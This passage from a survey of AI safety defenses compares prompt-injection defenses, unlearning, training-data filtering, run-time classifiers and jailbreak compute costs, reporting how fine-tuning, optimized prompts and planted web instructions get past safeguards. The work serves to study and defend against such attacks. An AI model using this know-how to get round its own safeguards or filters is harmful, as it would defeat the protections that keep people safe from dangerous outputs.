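The twelve defenses all rely on a neural network to recognize or resist an attack. Ordinary program code may hold up better on narrow tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended systems over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output filter written in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A program can search for a secret supplied in advance, but harmful advice has no fixed wording to search for. The 15,000 attacks were not independent trials, because the attacker learned from earlier ones.

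Other systems, such as CaMeL, restrict what an agent can do. CaMeL has the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted data, so an injection can't redirect the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out because most of their attacks would certainly have failed. They add that these designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. For example, an agent that must read an email to find out what to do next can't plan everything in advance.

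Leaving them out was reasonable in a study of whether defenses break, but the comparison therefore lacks some of the most promising candidates. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for CaMeL and similar systems. The attacker knows the system's rules and can also try to talk the user into approving a harmful action. Besides successful attacks, the test measures how much useful work the agent still does compared with an undefended one, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the checks slow it down.

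## Removing dangerous knowledge by data filtering, unlearning or output filters

A developer worried about one subject, such as biological weapons, can keep it out of the training data, remove it from the trained model by unlearning, or filter the model's outputs. All three can stop a chatbot from giving useful answers to dangerous questions. They differ in how hard it is for an attacker to get those answers anyway, so their ranking depends on how much access the attacker has to the model.

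### Prompts and filters on unlearning benchmarks

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a short prompt or a simple filter would score as well as fine-tuning on the standard unlearning benchmarks. It assumed that users see only the model's outputs, ask ordinary questions, and do not attempt jailbreaks.

TOFU, one of these benchmarks, contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while it still answers questions about the rest. A prompt telling the model to forget had no effect. But when GPT-4 checked each answer for the names of the authors to be forgotten, the system withheld 92% to 98% of the answers it should have withheld and still answered over 99% of the other questions correctly. A program that only searched for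 the names did about as well, because nearly every question names exactly one author. TOFU's creators had tried unlearning methods and found it hard to make the model forget the chosen authors while keeping it useful.

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, on which random guessing scores about 25%. The questions are harmless, but experts wrote them to stand in for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Thaker and colleagues compared a prompt and an input filter with published results for RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal response to dangerous text toward a random direction. They also used MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Its virology questions cover ordinary course material that a safe model should still answer.

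| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU, all | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% | 52.4% |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% | 41.6% |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 25.9% |

The paper's conclusion that such simple methods are comparable to fine-tuning holds for TOFU and for some weaker unlearning methods on WMDP, but not for RMU on biology. There, RMU removed 84% of the model's lead over guessing, compared with 42% for the filter. The drawback was that RMU also reduced the model to guessing on the virology questions.

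The filter was a small language model with a one-sentence instruction, so its result is weak evidence about filters in general. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, ran a similar filter on the newer model Qwen3-14B. It refused 47% of the WMDP biology questions and 28% of the MMLU questions. In their own method, a language model summarizes examples of the forbidden subject as short written rules, and the filter compares each query with the nearest rules. This filter refused 96% of the biology questions and 3% of the MMLU questions. Because it did better on both, a stricter setting alone can't explain the gain. However, it had examples of what to block, which the simpler filter lacked.

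### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

Suppose that model *A* never learned a subject, and that model *B* knows it but sits behind a filter *F*. If

*F(B(q)) = A(q) for every question q in the test*

then every score calculated from the answers is the same for both systems. More questions of the same kind won't separate them. A tester has to change something else, for example by removing the filter, adding text to the prompt, or fine-tuning the weights.

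Outputs occasionally reveal hidden knowledge. Thaker and colleagues' filter responded to a suspicious question by telling the model to give a wrong answer. If the filter had caught every question and the model had obeyed, the score would have been close to zero. A model that didn't know the answers would score about 25% by guessing, so a score far below that would show that it recognized the right answers and avoided them.

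TOFU also proposes a statistical test of whether an unlearned model behaves like one retrained without the data about the forgotten authors. A filter would fail this test, but Thaker and colleagues reply that a user never has both models to compare, so the test may reject methods that work well in practice. Their argument is reasonable for a hosted chatbot with honest users. Thaker and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to show the advantage of changing the weights evaluate the weights directly.

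### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn the WMDP biology material from Llama 3 8B. They then ran five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

They first ranked the methods without any attack, by an unlearning score:

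*score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 25%)*

A score of 1 means that the model can only guess on WMDP and has lost no other ability. Circuit breaking scored highest, at 0.96. TAR, a method designed to survive fine-tuning, scored lowest, at 0.09, because the model could barely write fluently afterwards. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for five of the eight methods under the most successful attack of each kind, along with fluency on a scale from 0 to 1.

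| Unlearning method | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| RepNoise | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| RMU | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |

Circuit breaking resists prompt-based attacks better than RMU but is more vulnerable to tampering. Neither method is much use to a developer who releases the weights, because tampering restores most of the knowledge they were meant to remove. For six of the eight methods tested, a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

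Tampering with a model's weights is also a useful test for models whose weights stay secret. On 64 of the 65 versions that Che and colleagues tested, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also ran private prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what a prompt attack might extract, though all 65 versions came from one base model.

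### Small changes that reversed the verdict

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the resistance suggested by TAR's 36% depended on the details of the attack. The paper re-examined TAR and RepNoise, whose developers had both reported that their safeguards withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples.

RepNoise is meant to stop a model from answering harmful questions. Its developers tested it against attacks that train the model on examples, and they always kept the examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and settings but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

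They did the same with three of the attacks on TAR, each lasting 1,000 steps. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised WMDP biology accuracy to about 45%. When each attack was run five times, the best attempt exceeded 60% for all three, close to the original model's accuracy. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the developers had not misreported anything. However, they had run each attack only once, while an attacker can make several attempts.

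Other small changes mattered as much. Replacing the developers' own code with a widely used training program made the attacks more reliable, as did a minor change to the learning rate schedule. TAR seems to have worked largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, an obstacle that disappears once the attacker stabilizes them. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported the average, but 20 of them were one kind of fine-tuning on one dataset with different settings.

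An early version of TAR scored differently on WMDP biology depending on how it was tested, even with its weights unchanged. It scored about 25% in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people read the full answers. A later version no longer had this weakness but became overcautious about harmless biology.

Their best evidence that the knowledge was still there came from training the models on harmless data. If a model has lost its knowledge of a subject, training on other subjects should not bring it back. Yet training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and training on general biology papers restored most of the TAR model's WMDP score. General biology is somewhat related to WMDP, so the TAR result is slightly weaker evidence than the RepNoise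 result.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the search for effective attack settings part of the test. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they comply with a harmful request. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack on it, including five that researchers had specially hardened. The hardened model that resisted attack best, a version of TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on a test of general knowledge had already fallen from about 45% to 18%.

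Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its general ability. Without that limit, the attack that appeared most harmful on one model was one that cut its general accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged agrees to every request but probably can't give much useful help. The benchmark covers safeguards that make a model refuse, so it provides no evidence about models that never learned the subject.

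### Keeping the subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on two passes through 24,453 biology papers, about 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps in total. One attack took 17 hours on two data-center GPUs. The filtered models still scored low on WMDP biology after the attacks. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model, and it failed more than ten times sooner.

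Choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question gives 46%, so a model can score in the forties without knowing any biology. This weakens the evidence from TAR's jump to 45% in chat format. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each one.

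| Training data | Multiple choice | Options rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Filtered by keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The filtered model scored no better than chance on the harder version of the test, but above chance on ordinary multiple choice. The unfiltered model also had little dangerous knowledge, which limits how far any method could lower the score. These results don't show whether filtering would protect a much more capable model equally well.

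Filtering did not win every comparison with circuit breaking:

| Attack | Better method |
|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | circuit breaking |
| Optimized prompts | data filtering |
| Altered activations | circuit breaking with extra adversarial training on multiple choice, data filtering on the harder version |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | data filtering |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | data filtering |
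| Supplying the relevant text in the prompt | circuit breaking |

Training on Wikipedia text is a cleaner version of Qi and colleagues' test with harmless data. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models unchanged, as one would expect if they had no dangerous knowledge to recover.

The last row shows the main weakness of data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the abstract along with each question. The filtered models could find the answer in the abstract and use it. An attacker could supply text from a search tool in the same way, although someone who can find the right document may not need a chatbot to read it. Circuit breaking stopped the model from using the abstract, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone. No model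 resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the text.

Filtering also works better on facts than on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke than models trained with it. Their explanation is that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any specific knowledge. A developer who wants a polite model therefore can't rely on evidence that filtering removes knowledge.

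### How much fine-tuning undoes filtering

Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured resistance differently, by counting how many tokens of medical text an attacker needs before the filtered model predicts medical articles as well as an unfiltered one.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing whole documents from training data with removing single tokens. Token filtering can delete a medical sentence from an otherwise useful page. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, and undoing token filtering took 13 times as much as undoing RMU.

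Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a further step. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of it in reverse. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed documents. These are their results for models of about one billion weights:

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Relative to document filtering |
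|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered model, as an alternative to filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a filtered model, in addition to filtering. A reader who compares only the method names will therefore see the two studies rank RMU and filtering in opposite orders.

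Document filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment but withstood 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues'. The models differed in size and the subjects in breadth, but the gap probably comes mostly from how each experiment defined success. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it has learned enough facts to answer hard questions. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that broke each model fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attack but reported it at one learning rate. After what happened to TAR, the 300-million-token experiment needs to be repeated with a wider search.

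The studies agree that filtering outlasts unlearning, but the advantage ranges from 1.5 times to more than ten. Even the largest advantage would not stop a determined group with the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

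Developers must find the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method that tolerates missed documents. During pretraining, the developer steers what the model learns about the dangerous subject into a chosen set of weights, and can then delete them. Related methods have worked when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples.

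### The order at each level of access

The table combines these results with earlier ones on filters and refusal training. "Inferred" marks a cell where the evidence comes from a different level of access.

| Method | Outputs only | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Tested: close to guessing on the harder questions, but fails if the prompt contains the text | Inferred: should hold at least as well as with open weights | Tested: outlasts unlearning, by a disputed margin |
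| Unlearning | Tested: 27% to 39% on WMDP biology under prompt attacks | Inferred: fails unless the company screens the examples | Tested: 57% to 71% within 16 steps, apart from TAR |
| Input or output filter | Tested: the best refuses over 93% of plain questions, but adaptive attacks often succeed | Inferred: the company can keep it in place | No test needed: users can omit it |
| Refusal training | Tested: jailbreaks often succeed | Tested: ten examples broke GPT-3.5's refusals | Tested: fails on all 21 models in TamperBench |

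When users can access only the model's outputs, a good run-time filter is a strong choice against ordinary users. It refuses nearly all dangerous questions, barely reduces the model's general knowledge, and can block an answer that the model has read in a supplied document. Data filtering is weaker in this setting because it can't block answers from supplied documents. With open weights, data filtering is the best of the four methods, and a run-time filter gives no protection. Unlearning is never clearly the best. Its strongest result is from circuit breaking against supplied text, where a run-time filter could probably do the same job.

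The middle column has the least evidence. Che and colleagues cite the only direct result, an older experiment on a model whose weights OpenAI kept secret. Unlike a publisher of open weights, a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the uploaded examples, mix in safety examples during training, repair the model afterwards, and keep its filters running. But customers can try to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones.

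Hossain and colleagues ran an attack like this on open models, using at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Booster, a safeguard they had tuned against that attack, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same type of attack raised the harm score to at least 0.82 with every safeguard in the experiment. Some methods that are useless for open-weight models may therefore still help protect models offered through a fine-tuning service, and researchers who test only the strongest attacker will miss them.

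### Whether the comparison is fair

Many unlearning researchers object to comparing filters with changes to the weights. A filter leaves the knowledge in the model, so they think it has not unlearned anything and its score on TOFU or WMDP is irrelevant. They are right about what "unlearning" should mean, and also that a filter's good score is no reason to release the weights.

Comparing output filters with unlearning is still useful because a developer is choosing a way to prevent harm, and the planned deployment determines which column of results matters. If a company hosts its model and never releases the weights, an attacker can't remove the filter, and that is as real a property of the system as any property of the weights. Without the comparison, the company could overlook a cheap option. Thaker and colleagues also note that when the aim is to protect someone's private data, unlearning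 does not remove the data from copies of the weights that are already public.

The fine-tuning results further weaken the objection. If changes to the weights deserve their own category because they are permanent, most unlearning doesn't belong in it, since 16 steps of fine-tuning can reverse it. The more important distinction is whether the model ever learned the subject, and only methods used during pretraining can prevent it from doing so.

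However, a company may later publish a model that it once only hosted, or thieves may copy the weights, and the last column then applies permanently to every copy. A developer should therefore choose a method based on the widest access that attackers are likely to gain over the model's lifetime. If that includes the weights, the developer has to decide before pretraining, and can spread the cost of filtering over all later queries. Leaderboards that rank hosted and open models together obscure this choice because they combine results from different columns.

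A company that hosts its model can also turn the main weakness of data filtering into an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train a model without the dangerous subject, then connect it to a database of the missing papers only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. The model would still lack that knowledge when anyone else used it.

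## Counting the compute of attackers and defenders

Tests usually limit an attacker to a number of tries, but one try can take far more computing than another. Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the amount of computing an attacker needs to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a computer performs on numbers. Developers can also measure a defense's computing in FLOPs, which helps them compare a method that needs heavy training with one that adds a little work to every query.

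### An attack in operations

For each token that a language model reads or writes, each of its weights takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with *N* weights that processes *L* tokens therefore uses about

*C ≈ 2NL*

FLOPs, or floating-point operations, measure the compute used in a forward pass, the calculation from input to output. A model with 8 billion weights uses about 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs) to write 250 tokens. Attacks that follow gradients also need a backward pass, which uses about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass.

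Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks. JailBroken uses the least compute. It puts the request into a ready-made template, so each try takes one answer from the target and one verdict from the judge. PAIR also uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. GCG searches for a string to add to the request and compares 128 candidates at every step, which takes roughly 50 times as much compute as writing one answer.

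Each attack ran for up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests, stopping early on a request if it succeeded. For several step limits, a risk-compute curve plots the risk (the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded) against the average FLOPs spent per request. The curve's main summary is the compute to 50% risk, which is the average FLOPs per request at the first step limit where the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests.

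### Two tests of safety training

Tulu3 is a family of open models with 8 billion weights, and versions are available from each stage of training. After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it to favor the better of two answers. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

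| Tulu3 version | TFLOPs to 50% risk: GCG | PAIR | JailBroken | ASR after ten steps: GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 59 | 11 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | not reached | not reached | 52 | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 504 | 72 | 26 | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The SFT version was the most robust of the three aligned versions, and the later stages made the model easier to break. The same pattern appeared on a second benchmark, which shares some requests with the first. A developer who continues training a model after testing its safety therefore has to test it again. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the SFT version may also have refused more harmless requests.

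FLOP counts add little to the attack success rate (ASR) in this table because all four versions are the same size. The 50% threshold can also mislead. JailBroken barely reached it against the SFT version, so a slightly lower success rate would have changed the entry from 52 TFLOPs to "not reached". That label means only that ten steps were too few, whereas Huang and colleagues had run GCG for 500 steps.

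The other test compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional reinforcement learning for safety.

| Attack | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, SafeRL | TFLOPs to 50% risk, Qwen3-4B | TFLOPs to 50% risk, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The safety training appears to nearly double the risk if a researcher runs only GCG, but to cut it by almost a quarter if they run only PAIR. This is probably because SafeRL trained on attacks in ordinary language, which resemble PAIR's prompts much more than GCG's strings.

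An attacker who can choose between attacks would use PAIR on the original model and JailBroken on the SafeRL version, so the highest attack success rate (ASR) falls from 98% to 83%. The least compute needed to reach 50% risk rises only from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. The training helped by both measures, but by less than the PAIR result suggests. The compute needed to break the SafeRL version with JailBroken varied about fivefold between types of harm, and was much lower for cybercrime than for harassment.

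### How model size inflates the cost

FLOPs are less suitable for comparing targets of different sizes, because each query to a larger model takes more compute. Under GCG, the compute to 50% risk rose from 20.0 TFLOPs for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion weights) to 399.7 for the one with 7 billion, a 20-fold increase. Most of this increase comes from size, since the larger model is about 15 times as big and each step therefore takes about 15 times as much compute. The remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from needing more steps. The true factor is probably somewhat higher, because the judge uses the same amount of compute for both models. The larger model did resist GCG better, with an ASR of 73% instead of 99%.

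Under JailBroken, the compute required rose only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs as model size increased, and the ASR fell only from 99% to 94%. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives little protection against attacks that need little compute. The ASR supports this conclusion, but the FLOP figures are weaker evidence. An answer from the smallest model takes only about 0.25 TFLOPs, so most of the 8.2 must come from the judge, which has 8 billion weights and which a real attacker could replace by reading the answers.

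The judge's compute is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which gives the judge's average input as around 2,000 tokens. At that length, each verdict would take 32 TFLOPs, about four times the reported total for the whole attack. The absolute totals are therefore less reliable than the ASRs.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) corrects for model size by dividing an attack's FLOPs by the FLOPs used to pretrain the target. If all the models in a family were trained on the same text, both numbers grow in proportion to size, so size cancels out. Reporting the number of attack steps alongside the FLOPs would also work.

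An attacker doesn't always have to run the target model while searching for an attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and then tried them on Qwen3-8B, which is 16 times the size. The strings worked on 15% of the requests in the first benchmark and 6% in the second. Success soon leveled off, so a longer search on the small model would probably not have helped much.

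The paper argues that FLOPs convert into money, time or energy by a fixed factor. This is roughly true for attackers who run the model on their own hardware. But someone who attacks a chatbot through an API (a programming interface) faces query fees, waiting time and account bans, so some benchmarks report a dollar cost per jailbreak. A provider could make such attacks much more expensive by banning accounts faster, without changing the FLOPs per query.

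All of these attacks used little compute in absolute terms. GCG took 3 to 10 hours on a single GPU for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. JailBroken and PAIR took 9 to 18 seconds. Needing 20 times as much compute may not deter any attackers.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, has measured attacks by how long they take its experts. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported times for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that consistently gets detailed harmful answers from a model.

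| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Two kinds of request to one model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, though the institute still broke every system it tested.

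Expert hours include the work of thinking of an attack, which FLOPs leave out. They also apply equally well to a model alone and a model behind filters. But they depend on the experts' skill and prior knowledge. Davies, who calls time a "pretty rough metric", explains that his team broke the older model in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Hours therefore measure the effort of discovering an attack. Once somebody publishes an attack that took seven hours to find, the next person can copy it in minutes.

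Hours and queries can also rank defenses differently. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack several versions of their filters, and counted a serious failure when one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Two versions each had about nine serious failures per million queries. Attackers took 33 hours on average to find one in the first version and longer in the second, where the only attack that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours. But the two versions had only five and two serious failures in total, and the team changed the questions and prizes between the tests, so we can't tell from either hours or queries which version was safer.

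### Fixed costs and costs per query

Over its lifetime, a defense costs

*F + vN*

where *F* is the fixed cost, *v* is the cost per query and *N* is now the number of queries, not weights. Two defenses cost the same when

*N = (F₁ − F₂) / (v₂ − v₁)*

Suppose a training method uses 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs once and adds nothing per query. This is about what it takes to train a model with 8 billion weights on 8 billion tokens, since the forward and backward passes together use about six FLOPs per weight per token. Suppose also that a filter needs no compute to set up and uses 4 × 10¹² FLOPs per query, which is enough for a model with 1 billion weights to read 2,000 tokens. The two will have used the same amount of compute after (4 × 10²⁰) / (4 × 10¹²) = 10⁸ queries.

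A service with 10 million queries a day reaches 100 million queries in ten days, after which the training method uses less total compute. A company with 10,000 queries a day would need 27 years. It will have replaced the model and repeated the training long before then, so *N* should count only the queries that one version of the model receives.

The number of ordinary queries refused also grows with *N*. Over 10⁸ ordinary queries, a filter with a 0.38% refusal rate refuses 380,000, and one with a 0.05% rate refuses 50,000. A developer may care more about this difference than about compute.

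Chen and colleagues report both training time and time per query. Two methods that fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B took 4.2 and 5.5 hours of training. Adding a fixed example of a refusal to the prompt took about 0.05 seconds per query, and a method that generates five answers and ranks them took 7.5 seconds. If everything ran on the same hardware, the fixed example would use as much compute as the 4.2-hour training run after about 300,000 queries, and the five-answer method would do so after about 2,000.

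The break-even point matters only if the defenses protect about equally well. In the same tests, the average ASR was 30.3% for the 4.2-hour method and 2.8% for the fixed example. The trained model also refused 28.0% of one set of harmless prompts, while the model using the fixed example refused 9.2%. Given these results, which come from the fixed example's own developers, few services would choose the training method at any *N*.

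### Filters that run only when needed

The original Constitutional Classifiers of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to a model's compute. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that design as a baseline for three newer designs.

| Design | Computing, relative to the rebuilt original | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious failures per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
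| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The 3.5% is a share of the rebuilt system's compute, not the guarded model's. If the rebuilt system also added about 23.7% to the guarded model's compute, the newest design adds about 0.8%.

The newer designs save computing by using the expensive filter rarely. If a first stage costs *v₁* per query and sends a share *e* of the traffic to a second stage that costs *v₂*, the average cost is

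*v = v₁ + e · v₂*

In the third design, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to the second, for a total of 0.43*v₂*. The newest design replaces the first filter with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already produced. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a small separate filter with 4 billion weights needs 8 billion. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055*v₂*, or one eighth of the third design's compute. A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so developers can make the probe very sensitive without refusing many harmless queries.

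Some of the improvement came from a newer filter model and more efficient software rather than the new designs. These two changes alone cut the single filter's compute to a third. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05% in the newest, but it was already 0.073% in the rebuilt original.

The evidence that the newest design is more robust is also fairly weak. Paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious failure in 198,000 queries. A design with the rebuilt original's failure rate would average 3.7 failures in that many queries, but it would have one or none about 12% of the time, even if the queries were independent. Experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks in the third design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

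### Adversarial training and larger models

Nearly all the compute for adversarial training counts toward *F*. Howe and colleagues tested the method on text classifiers, such as spam detectors, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%.

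Making a model larger without this training was much less reliable. On movie reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest, but on spam it was higher for a model with 6.7 billion weights than for one with 124 million. Results from late 2025 also suggest that more capable models are not automatically safer. Davies found only a weak link between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and credits the recent gains to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and safety training.

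Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, but each round took more compute, so they used more FLOPs in total. For a task such as spam detection, where the smallest model was already 98% accurate, using a small model takes less compute.

In experiments by Howe and colleagues, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, an attacker could maintain an attack success rate of 2% with less than double the compute. If attack compute grew as the square root of training compute, for instance, 100 times as much training would force the attacker to use only ten times as much compute. The results shifted in the defender's favor as models grew, and the researchers think defense could eventually require less compute than attack if that trend continues.

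This comparison concerns growth rates, but the developer trains once, while the attacker uses compute on each text. On the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as pretraining cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%. The attack used 0.0001% as much compute as pretraining per text, so the defense took about as much compute as attacking ten texts. However, the researchers trained the models against strings at the end of a text, and no model became reliably robust to strings at the beginning.

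### Longer reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. This takes no additional training, so nearly all of the extra compute is in *v*. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest.

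Longer reasoning worked best when the right behavior was clear. When a web page contained a planted instruction to output a certain word, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings as reasoning increased. Longer reasoning helped little against a program that reworded harmful requests, because the rewording often removed any sign of bad intent and the model's rules then arguably allowed it to answer. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, although a monitor could detect unusually short reasoning.

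Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in 12 open models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. By the 2*NL* estimate, the extra tokens take about 1,000 TFLOPs per query, 250 times as much as the filter in the break-even example. A developer who already uses long reasoning to get better answers gets this protection with no extra compute, but one who wants only the protection should probably try a filter first. Longer reasoning made no clear difference on harmful requests.

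The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself, which some services show to users. For one model with 14 billion weights, the reasoning stayed clean in about 90% of cases with 100 tokens but in less than 20% with 16,000. Each extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful, so the risk accumulates as it does over repeated attempts. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret key leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but a planted instruction does no harm there unless the model acts on it.

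Long reasoning also distorts measurements of attack compute in FLOPs. *Risk Under Pressure* counts every token the target generates as part of the attacker's compute, so a model that reasons for 100 times as long would appear to take far more compute to break, even if the attack succeeded after the same number of tries.

The compute needed for protection at run time also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute at run time adds more robustness to models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training. A developer who reduces *F* may therefore need a larger *v* to get the same protection, or may be unable to reach it.

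## Safety leaderboards and defense benchmarks

Few companies attack a model themselves before they choose a defense or a supplier, so most rely on published comparisons. Research suites test many defenses on the same model, so differences in the results should come from the defenses. Leaderboards rank released models, such as Claude and Gemini, with whatever defenses their makers have added.

### Sixteen defenses on one model

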